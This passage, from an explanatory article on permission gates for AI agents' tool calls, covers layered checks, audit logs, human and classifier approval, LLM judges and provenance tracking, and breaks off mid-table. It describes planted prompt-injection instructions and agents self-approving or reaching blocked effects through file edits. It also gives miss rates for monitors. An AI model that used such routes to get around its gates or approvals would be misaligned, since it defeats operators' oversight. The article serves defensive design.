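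The last call passes every check, although the clerk's task has nothing to do with customer 402. Permissions written for that specific task could stop it.

### Whether layers multiply safety

The usual case for several checks is that a harmful call has to get past all of them. Suppose the keyword list misses 40% of harmful calls, argument inspection misses 30% and the role check misses 50%. Multiplying the rates gives

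0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06

so the gate would miss only 6% of harmful calls. But the multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more or less likely. If the calls that argument inspection misses are also ones that the other two miss, the gate misses 30%, and the extra checks have added nothing. The three rates alone can't show where between 0 and 30% the true figure lies.

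Some overlap is likely, because certain harmful calls have nothing wrong with them that any of the checks examines, such as the refund of 45 that only a planted instruction asked for. Suppose 20% of harmful calls are of this kind and all three checks miss them. To keep the same overall rates, the checks must miss 25%, 12.5% and 37.5% of the remaining calls. Even if those misses are independent, the combined rate is

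0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.375 ≈ 0.21

That is three and a half times the figure from simple multiplication, though each check is exactly as good as before.

An attacker can also try more than once. With a 6% miss rate and ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. When Agentao denies a call, it returns a message telling the model not to pursue the same action by other means, but that is only an instruction in the prompt. A harness can enforce a limit by ending the run after a few denials.

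False stops accumulate more reliably. If the checks wrongly stop 10%, 3% and 2% of harmless calls, independently of one another, the gate stops

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.144

or about 14%. Even if the false stops overlap as much as possible, the total is 10%, and if they never overlap it is 15%. At 14% per call, and with independence from one call to the next, about four in five tasks of ten harmless calls would run into at least one false stop.

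A new check is therefore most useful when it examines something the others don't. In the table of seven calls, only the role check looks at who is asking. A second list of suspicious words would mostly catch the same calls as the first and add false alarms of its own.

### Policy-First Tooling: what each layer added

Sigdel and Baral tested the gate, called Policy-First Tooling, at five levels of strictness. The fourth level, which constrained arguments and budgets, prevented 59.7% of unsafe calls. The strictest level also required approval for risky calls and removed secrets from outputs. It prevented 68.1% of unsafe calls, but successful runs fell from six to three out of 45.

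Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.25 for both). The gate requested only about one approval across the 45 runs, so the test provides almost no evidence about the value of approvals.

Stricter policies reduced wasted effort. The simulated workflows executed 3.77 calls for every call the task needed with no policy, and 1.38 with the strictest one. The slowest 5% of calls took at least 14.65 milliseconds with no policy and at least 7.04 with the strictest. Sigdel and Baral attribute the shorter delays to early denials and limits on retries, so part of the reduction comes from abandoning tasks sooner.

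Policy-First Tooling has a fourth verdict, *transform*, which lets a call continue after the gate has changed it, for example by removing a secret. In the published algorithm, the gate evaluates the call, records the decision, obtains any approval and then applies the changes without evaluating the call again. A faulty transformation could therefore produce a call that the policy would have denied. Docker's agent avoids this problem by checking rewritten arguments again.

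The gate adds up weighted scores for the risk of the tool, the arguments and the context, and requests approval if the total reaches a threshold. This means two low scores can offset a high one. With equal weights, an argument risk of 0.9 and scores of 0.1 for the tool and context average 0.37, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Using the highest score instead would avoid this but lead to more approval requests. Deny rules apply separately, so the weakness affects only the choice between *allow* and *ask*.

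### AEGIS: scanning the content first

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gate that developers can add to 14 agent frameworks. It intercepts a tool call and sends it to a separate service, which processes it in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for seven kinds of danger, such as attempts to smuggle commands into a database query.
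3. It checks the call against the developer's policies, which are written as JSON schemas.

AEGIS blocks calls that violate a policy, holds high-risk calls for a person to review and allows the rest. When it assigns a risk category, it gives the content of the arguments priority over words in the tool's name, so a dangerous call isn't classed as safe just because the tool has a harmless name. AEGIS extracts at most 10,000 pieces of text from a call so that an enormous call can't overload it. If a call exceeds this limit, AEGIS marks it as suspicious instead of assuming that the unread part is harmless.

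Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test suite and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is small compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the gate would catch new attacks. The researchers assembled the suite themselves from known techniques, and they acknowledge that their patterns may miss unfamiliar variants. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of all attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 48. The three stages also examine only the call, so the result doesn't show how a gate would handle a user who lacks permission.

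All six false alarms came from ordinary database queries that combined conditions with `OR`, which one of the patterns treats as a sign of attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest fixing such cases with exceptions for particular tools. It isn't clear how these would work, because AEGIS gives its content scan priority over exceptions set on the server. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher for an agent that mostly writes database queries.

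The formula used earlier for keyword lists applies here too. If 2% of calls were harmful and AEGIS caught all of them, about 63% of its flags would be correct at a 1.2% false-alarm rate. If only 0.1% of calls were harmful, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

### Agentao: denials before exceptions

Agentao has no published measurements. Jin and colleagues state that they did not test how accurately it enforces permissions, how much delay it adds or how many tasks it disrupts. Its value as an example is that it sets out the complete order of decisions:

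1. Deny anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that isn't marked as read-only.
3. Deny anything that matches a prohibition for this particular run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the host application.
5. Apply the first matching rule from the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, ask if the tool's definition requires confirmation, and otherwise allow.

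The first three steps can only deny, so a broad allow rule further down can't override their denials. Among the host's rules, however, the first match applies, so the `git` rules would have to go in the opposite order from OpenCode's, with the ask rule for `git push *` above the allow rule for `git *`.

The procedure rejects malformed calls and unknown tools, which is why the paper calls it conservative, but step 6 allows any known tool that no rule covers and whose definition doesn't require confirmation. If the shop registered `archive_customer` without that requirement and forgot to write a rule for it, every clerk's agent could archive customers unless the permission mode covered the tool. Changing the final *allow* to *deny* would make the procedure refuse these calls.

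### What the log has to record

When a customer complains about a refund, the shop has to find out whether the policy was wrong, a check failed or the harness ignored the verdict. A list of completed calls isn't enough for that. For the refused payment of 900, a useful record might look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_11",
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:14:03Z",
  "user": "clerk-12",
  "agent": "support",
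  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-318", "amount": 900 },
  "policy_version": "41",
  "checks": {
    "keywords": { "verdict": "ask", "rule": "word-refund" },
    "arguments": { "verdict": "deny", "rule": "clerk-refund-limit" },
    "role": { "verdict": "allow", "rule": "clerk-tools" }
  },
  "errors": [],
  "verdict": "deny",
  "outcome": "not run"
}
```

The separate verdicts let the shop measure how often the checks fail together, which is an input to the layering arithmetic. To collect them, the gate has to run every check even after one has returned *deny*. The record should include the policy version because the limit may have changed since the call. For paths and addresses, it should include both the text the model sent and the canonical form that the gate compared. If a person approved the call, it should also include that person's name and what they saw.

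The log should show whether a rule forbade a call or no rule allowed it, because the second case may only need a new rule. Cedar makes this possible by returning a list of the policies that determined each decision, which is empty when it denies a call because nothing permits it. Policy-First Tooling adds a hint about how to fix a refused call, such as using a path inside the workspace.

One record per call can still leave a gap if the harness crashes halfway. Agentao therefore requires separate events for the decision, the tool's start and its completion or failure, in that order. If the log contains a start but no ending, the refund may or may not have gone out, and the shop has to check with its payment provider before retrying. Denied and cancelled calls also need a decision and a final event, so that nobody mistakes them for completed actions.

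AEGIS signs each log record and includes in it a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous record, so that later tampering can be detected. If someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one, and an auditor can detect the mismatch. An auditor can't use the chain to find events that the harness never recorded. Detecting the deletion of the most recent records also requires a separate copy of the latest hash.

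The log collects sensitive information from every task, including customers' details and any secrets in the arguments. Jin and colleagues advise protecting it like other sensitive data. In the shop, the agent should not have permission to read the log, because a planted instruction could otherwise make it retrieve every customer's records from that one file.

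## When the rules do not decide: approval by a person or a model

After an *ask* verdict, the outcome depends on whoever answers. In the shop, the clerk decides whether a refund of 40 to customer C-318 is right. Some products now let a language model answer instead, because people who must approve hundreds of calls tend to stop reading them.

### What an approval has to cover

If the prompt reads only "Process the refund?", the clerk can't notice that the agent wrote 450 instead of 45. The prompt has to show the tool, the customer and the amount that the harness will actually use. The clerk's answer should apply only to that call, so the harness has to prompt again if the amount or the customer changes.

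The approval also has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach. Vuppala argues in Biometric Update that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala recommends proof that an agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check. A coding agent with a shell may be able to type into the terminal that displays the approval question. In auto mode, Claude Code by default blocks the model from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal pane. Anthropic treats such keystrokes as the model changing its own permissions.

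Even when a prompt shows the exact command, the user may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show just a raw command on one line.

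The shop's gate can do better by looking up the order and displaying "Refund 40 to C-318 for a lamp that cost 45". Ordinary code should write that line, because if the model wrote it, a planted instruction could make a harmful call sound harmless.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Claude Code partly makes this distinction. If the user adds a comment to a "No", Claude receives it as the reason and continues working, while a "No" without a comment in the main conversation ends the turn.

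### How "don't ask again" widens a policy

When Claude Code asks permission to run `npm test`, it also offers to stop asking about `npm test *`, which covers that command with any arguments. A user who accepts approves more than the command they were asked about. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves such rules for shell commands permanently and normally applies them to every later session in the same code repository, whereas approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything it would allow.

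If the shop's harness offered the same choice for `issue_refund`, a clerk could approve a refund of 40, tick the box and not be asked about the next refund, even if it was 190 and went to a different customer. The clerk would have changed the shop's policy in the middle of a task. It would be safer to limit the saved approval to one customer, a maximum amount and the current day.

Many users accept broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips all prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand. Most of these rules permit interpreters such as Python, which can run any code.

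Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A harness that turns twenty quick approvals into a rule could therefore make a tired user's habit permanent. In Claude Code, an explicit ask rule takes precedence over a saved approval, so a team can keep the approval prompts it considers essential.

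### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic stated in its first article on auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and gave a figure of 97% in its August 2026 article. Writers often cite such numbers as evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 2% of the calls that reach a person are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of all calls. A reviewer who rejected 7% at random would approve only 93%, yet would let through 93% of the harmful ones. The 93% figure does show how many prompts people answer for each call they stop.

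Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people object when they engage with a question. But a user may reject a plan just because they want different work done, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous calls users approved.

A better test needs calls that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Each tester saw one prompt in which the vendor had replaced the text with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode's classifier. The published totals give this breakdown:

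| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore lowered the testers' catch rate, but most of them missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

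The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have stopped in this study.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives less direct support for the same conclusion. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and some of the actions they approved may not have needed close review.

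Asking users to write the rules in advance may not help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews calls that Claude Code would otherwise ask the user about. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

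Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. It then allows most read-only actions and file edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. In auto mode, it ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code to run, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier's review.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, in which developers write standing instructions. Claude Code removes tool results, so text from a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad call. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked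 up the job number or invented it.

In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far when it also received the explanations and tool results. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier reviews each call in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that errs towards blocking. If it flags the call, it reviews the same material again with written reasoning. In Anthropic's original tests, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous calls missed from 6.6% to 17%.

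The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts that deliberately left the target or the level of risk unclear. It missed far more of the dangerous actions:

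| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |

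Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of task and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Their result fits Anthropic's account of the misses, since consent is hardest to judge when requests are vague. They also found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file.

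Those tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its rules. In a later trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but in a set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

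Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models without it, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds. The effect of review was clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded in the same tests without review and 5.83% succeeded when a model reviewed the calls. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

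When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can try another approach. Ending the session instead would be impractical because, with a false-stop rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session of 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false stop. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the call.

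### Google's semantic governance policies

Google has a similar judge in preview as of November 2026. An administrator writes rules in plain English, and a gateway intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes. A language model then checks the call against the rules and the user's request. According to Google Cloud, the call must pass both checks. The judge receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the rules, the list of tools and the proposed call. It can only allow or deny the call, so it cannot refer a doubtful case to a person.

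Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. Under one rule, unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete draft emails, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

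Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. Sehrawat advises customers to review the verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them, and to put facts a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, so a company that relies on the judge should turn streaming off for the agents it covers.

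Some of Google's sample rules don't need a language model. One accepts refunds only if `amount` is $80 or less, which a line of code can check. The judge is more useful for deciding whether an email reveals unreleased results, because that depends on what the text means.

### A decision gate with a probability threshold

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a decision gate that combines code with a judge that gives probabilities. Before the agent runs, a language model turns a company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a formula that combines the answers, and code that checks facts found in the records, such as dates and amounts. For an airline's cancellation tool, one question is whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation.

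Before each call that changes data, JevAct runs the code and puts the questions to a model called Kev-27B. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. If the code finds a violation or the formula isn't satisfied, JevAct discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong. After two rejections, the agent's next proposal runs without a check.

These choices suit a tool for correcting honest mistakes. If Kev gives a 30% chance that the customer confirmed, JevAct treats the answer as "yes". A gate meant to stop attacks would need to allow a call only if each required fact was very likely, and hold the call for a person to review once no revisions were left.

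The high bar for rejection produces few false alarms but many misses. On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and two of the 159 correct ones. Of the wrong calls, 42 violated nothing the questions cover, because the questions are about the airline's policy and not the individual customer's request.

The researchers also measured how each part affected the agent's work. In a single trial on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

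| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code checks and Kev's questions | 72.0% |
| Every data-changing call sent back once | 50.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary code. The benefit of the verdicts also depended on the agent. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, sending back calls at random helped as much as the full gate.

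JevAct did better on telecom support tasks, where the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight agents. On these tasks, it also stopped agents from giving up too early, which isn't a permission decision. The gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

### What a judge adds and what can mislead it

Judges are useful because many sensible rules depend on meaning. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on the content of the change. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in `CLAUDE.md` files and estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce at most about 17% of them. The true share is probably lower, because the automated estimate gave credit for partial matches.

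A judge that is given the user's request can also catch calls that pass every fixed check. In the shop, suppose the agent tries to read customer 402's letter during a task about customer 318, or to pay a refund of 45 because of a planted instruction. The judge could stop both calls because the clerk never asked for either.

A judge's errors are hard to predict. A team can test a coded refund limit of 200 at 199, 200 and 201 and rely on the results, but a judge may handle those three cases correctly and fail on a fourth because of how the request is worded. Updating the judge's model can also change verdicts that the team has already tested.

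The text a judge reads can also influence its verdict. Removing tool results from that text blocks the most direct route, but a hijacked agent still writes the arguments of its calls, and the judge has to read those. ActGov limits this influence by having a model supply only a few facts and leaving the verdict to code.

### Letting a judge tighten but never loosen

A compromise is to let the judge make a rule's verdict stricter but never looser. The shop can do this by adding the judge as a fourth check in a gate where the strictest verdict wins. Google's design works this way alongside access control, because its judge can refuse a permitted call but can't grant a missing permission. Auto mode works differently:

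| Verdict from the rules | Judge's view | Tighten-only gate | Auto mode, in most cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Ask, because of an explicit rule | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Ask, because no rule matches | Allow | Ask | Allow |
| Allow, because of a narrow rule | Deny | Deny | Allow, without consulting the judge |

Under the tighten-only rule, text that fools the judge can't give the agent anything the fixed rules would have withheld. If an attacker gets the judge to approve a refund of 900, the limit of 200 still blocks it. The judge can still stop legitimate work by mistake, so it should turn doubtful calls into *ask* when someone is available to answer, and save *deny* for clear violations.

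The drawback of using both is that people still have to answer almost all the questions. In the earlier invented example, the keyword list flagged 159 calls, 12 of them harmful. If people and the judge performed as they did in Anthropic's tester study, people alone would let through about ten of the 12, and the judge alone about one. Using both would also let through about one, and people would still have to answer nearly 150 questions.

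When reviewers are inattentive, the tighten-only rule can leave them with a lot of reviewing for almost no extra safety. But a careful reviewer who independently caught 90% of harmful calls would stop most of those that the judge missed. People are more likely to be that careful when they get few questions and each one matters. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

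The shop could therefore apply the tighten-only rule where a mistake would be costly and let the judge decide routine cases. For example, an explicit ask rule could require a clerk to confirm every refund above 100, even if the judge approves it. For smaller refunds, the judge's approval could replace the clerk's confirmation, while code still enforced the limit and checked that the money goes to the customer who paid.

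## Rules that depend on earlier events, and how policies are written and tested

Some leaks and losses come from a series of calls that are each permitted, and a gate can catch them only if it remembers earlier calls. Suppose the shop gives its managers' agents a `send_email` tool and lets them read the payroll. A manager may open `/payroll/march.csv` and may write to a supplier, so a gate that judges each call by itself would let the agent open the payroll and then email the salaries to the supplier. It would also allow a series of five refunds of 199 to the same customer.

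### A gate with a memory

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider described monitors with this kind of memory as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each allowed combination of current state and action. If the table has no entry for an action in the current state, the monitor refuses the action.

The rule "no sending after a confidential read" needs only two states:

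| Current state | Confidential read | Send | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Allow, become exposed | Allow, stay clean | Allow, stay clean |
| Exposed | Allow, stay exposed | Deny | Allow, stay exposed |

The gate allows an agent to email the supplier and then open the payroll file, but it denies the email if the agent has already opened the file. The gate should switch to the exposed state as soon as it allows the read, without waiting for the result, because a read that appears to fail may still have delivered some of the file.

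The harness has to store the state where the model can't reset it. A sub-agent has to share its parent's state, because otherwise one agent could read the payroll and ask the other to send it. The rule also depends on the simpler checks, because argument inspection has to identify the confidential files and somebody has to list every tool that can send data out.

For the refunds, the state is the total paid to each customer that day, and the gate denies any refund that would take the total above 200.

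### What refusing calls can't achieve

A gate can check only the current run so far, and it can only refuse the next call. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step that it can detect in time. Theorists call such rules safety properties. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) credits security automata with characterising the safety properties that a monitor can enforce.

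A permission check can't enforce the rule "every customer with a broken lamp eventually gets a refund." No single step breaks the rule, because the agent may still pay however long it has delayed, and refusing calls can't make it pay. The shop can enforce a related rule instead, such as denying `archive_customer` while a refund is outstanding.

A gate also can't directly enforce the rule "the email must reveal nothing about the payroll". That rule means the email would have been the same whatever the salaries were, so checking it requires comparing the run with others in which the salaries were different. The two-state machine enforces a stricter rule instead. It stops the leak, but it also stops a manager who has looked at the payroll from emailing a supplier about lamps in the same session.

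### Following the data

A narrower rule would deny the email only if its content came from the payroll. This requires provenance tracking, which means recording where each piece of data came from and what later depended on it.

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that keeps these records as a graph of messages, tool calls and results. Its policies use Datalog, a language of if-then rules originally developed for querying databases. These three lines are the core of a rule against leaks:

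```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The part before `:-` holds if everything after it holds. The first two lines label an event as secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on one, through any number of steps. Two similar lines label anything influenced by an untrusted source as `Tainted`. The last line denies an external message that has both labels. A manager could therefore have the agent email payroll figures to an outside accountant, provided the agent hadn't also read a letter from a stranger.

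FORGE assumes that a model's message depends on every earlier message the model received. This is the safe assumption, because nobody can tell which parts of the input influenced the model. But in a single conversation, everything after the payroll read then counts as secret, just as in the two-state machine. The graph is more useful than that machine when several agents work from separate histories, or when a rule depends on where one argument came from.

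The Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), the monitor in *Causality Laundering*, can track individual fields of a result. It ranks sources from least to most trusted: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's input and system instructions. A call gets the lowest rank of any data it derives from, and by default ARM denies calls that rank below trusted tool output. If a contact record has a trusted name and an address supplied by a stranger, ARM can deny an email to that address without treating the name as suspect. However, someone has to assign ranks to the fields, and ARM needs information on which earlier data went into each call.

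The paper compares ARM with a simpler monitor that checks only whether an argument appeared somewhere in the session's history. ARM blocked all three test attacks, while the simpler monitor blocked none. ARM took less than a millisecond per decision. But each scenario was hand-built to require one of ARM's features, so the results show that the features work as designed but provide little evidence of how often they would help.

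FIDES and CaMeL also restrict where data can go. According to *Causality Laundering*, FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and enforces rules about where labelled data may flow. CaMeL derives the sequence of steps from the user's request, so text the agent reads later can't change the steps, and it limits where each value may be sent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL lowered task completion rates by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

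### When a refusal reveals something

Refusing a tool call can reveal information. In the main example in *Causality Laundering*, planted text gets an agent to request a protected file. The monitor denies the read, but the reason it gives reveals that the file exists, and the agent emails that fact to an outsider. A monitor that tracks only returned data would not detect this leak, because no data from the file reached the agent.

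ARM therefore adds each refusal to its graph and links it to the agent's next call, in case the refusal influenced that call. It then denies any call that can be traced back to a refusal through these links. Read literally, the published algorithm would record that denial too and link it to the following call, so one refusal could block everything the agent tried afterwards. An agent that wrote 450 instead of 45 could never correct the amount. But the paper warns that delayed leaks can get through, which suggests that the prototype is less strict. The paper acknowledges that these links will cause false alarms but doesn't measure how many.

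A simpler precaution is to give the same refusal whether or not a protected file exists. The shop could also apply ARM's rule only to calls that send data outside, so that the agent could still correct an ordinary mistake.

### Four checks written by hand

Someone still has to turn the shop's policy into rules. The most direct method is for an engineer to read the policy and write a short function for each important rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this method in *Reason Less, Verify More* using τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks where the agent must follow a written policy. The benchmark scores each run by the final state of a database.

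In its airline tasks, some tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking and report success. When Reddy and colleagues ran the tasks with GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

Four checks read the proposed call and the current database before any change is made. If a check fails, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. The table compares the refusals with the benchmark's reference solutions. A refusal counts as correct if the reference solution doesn't make that change either.

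| Check | What it denies | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 of 161 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't opened in this session | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | Removing bags or charging the wrong price for them | 2 of 42 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |

The second check depends on history, while the other three need only the call and the database.

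With the four checks, the agent completed 42.0% of 250 runs, up from 29.6%. A repeat with 750 new runs on the same tasks gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The checks also made success more consistent. The chance that all five attempts at a task succeed rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a check refused something. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on those 26 tasks, and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, where the increase could be chance. In one task, a simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The cancellation check relied on the booking record rather than the customer's claims, so agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts. No set-up without the checks succeeded in more than one.

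A stronger model made the same kind of mistake. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although Reddy and colleagues ran only five trials per task and didn't repeat the experiment.

The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. In one task, the agent was refused repeatedly, found no permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts. With GPT-5.2, three tasks went worse after the checks intervened. The code also allows a call if a check crashes, which avoids needless refusals but goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

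Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation check, but their evidence is mixed. They also tested a set of five checks, removing one at a time. Removing the cancellation check lowered success by only two points, and removing any one of the others raised it by three to six points. Those differences may be noise, but they don't support the idea that more checks are always better.

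The researchers wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the repeat shows that the gain wasn't sampling luck, but it doesn't show that the gain extends to new tasks. They also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped. Each refusal came with a reason, so the explanation may account for part of the improvement.

### NOMOS: compiling a policy document

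Hand-written checks take an engineer's time whenever the policy changes. NOMOS automates the work in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model turns the clauses into candidate rules, using a fixed vocabulary of conditions. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only rules that a majority of the attempts produced.
3. Code compares the candidates with the tools' schemas and repairs or rejects rules that can't work.
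4. Code saves the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

People prepare the vocabulary for NOMOS in advance and write code for each condition, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the booking is basic economy". A rule attaches one condition to one or more tools. Once the agent is running, NOMOS needs no language model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that the user approved a payment has no effect.

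A rule can either forbid a call while a condition holds or require a condition before allowing it. If the relevant fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a requirement blocks it. NOMOS therefore favours requirements for confirmations and authorisations. This avoids a problem in Cedar, which skips a faulty prohibition and so can allow a call that the rule was meant to block.

The third step matters because rules that look sensible can be unusable. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule. It reduced 79 candidate rules to ten for the airline policy and 53 to five for the retail policy. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues switched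 off all the automatic checks on candidates, and eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't function.

A rule can run without errors and still misstate the policy. In a trial on telecom tasks, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. To find such errors, NOMOS replays its rules over runs recorded without a gate and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in a successful run. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A company with logs of its agent's past calls could run the same test before switching on a new policy.

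Yu and colleagues ran τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the agent. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| | Data-changing calls that broke a rule, no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
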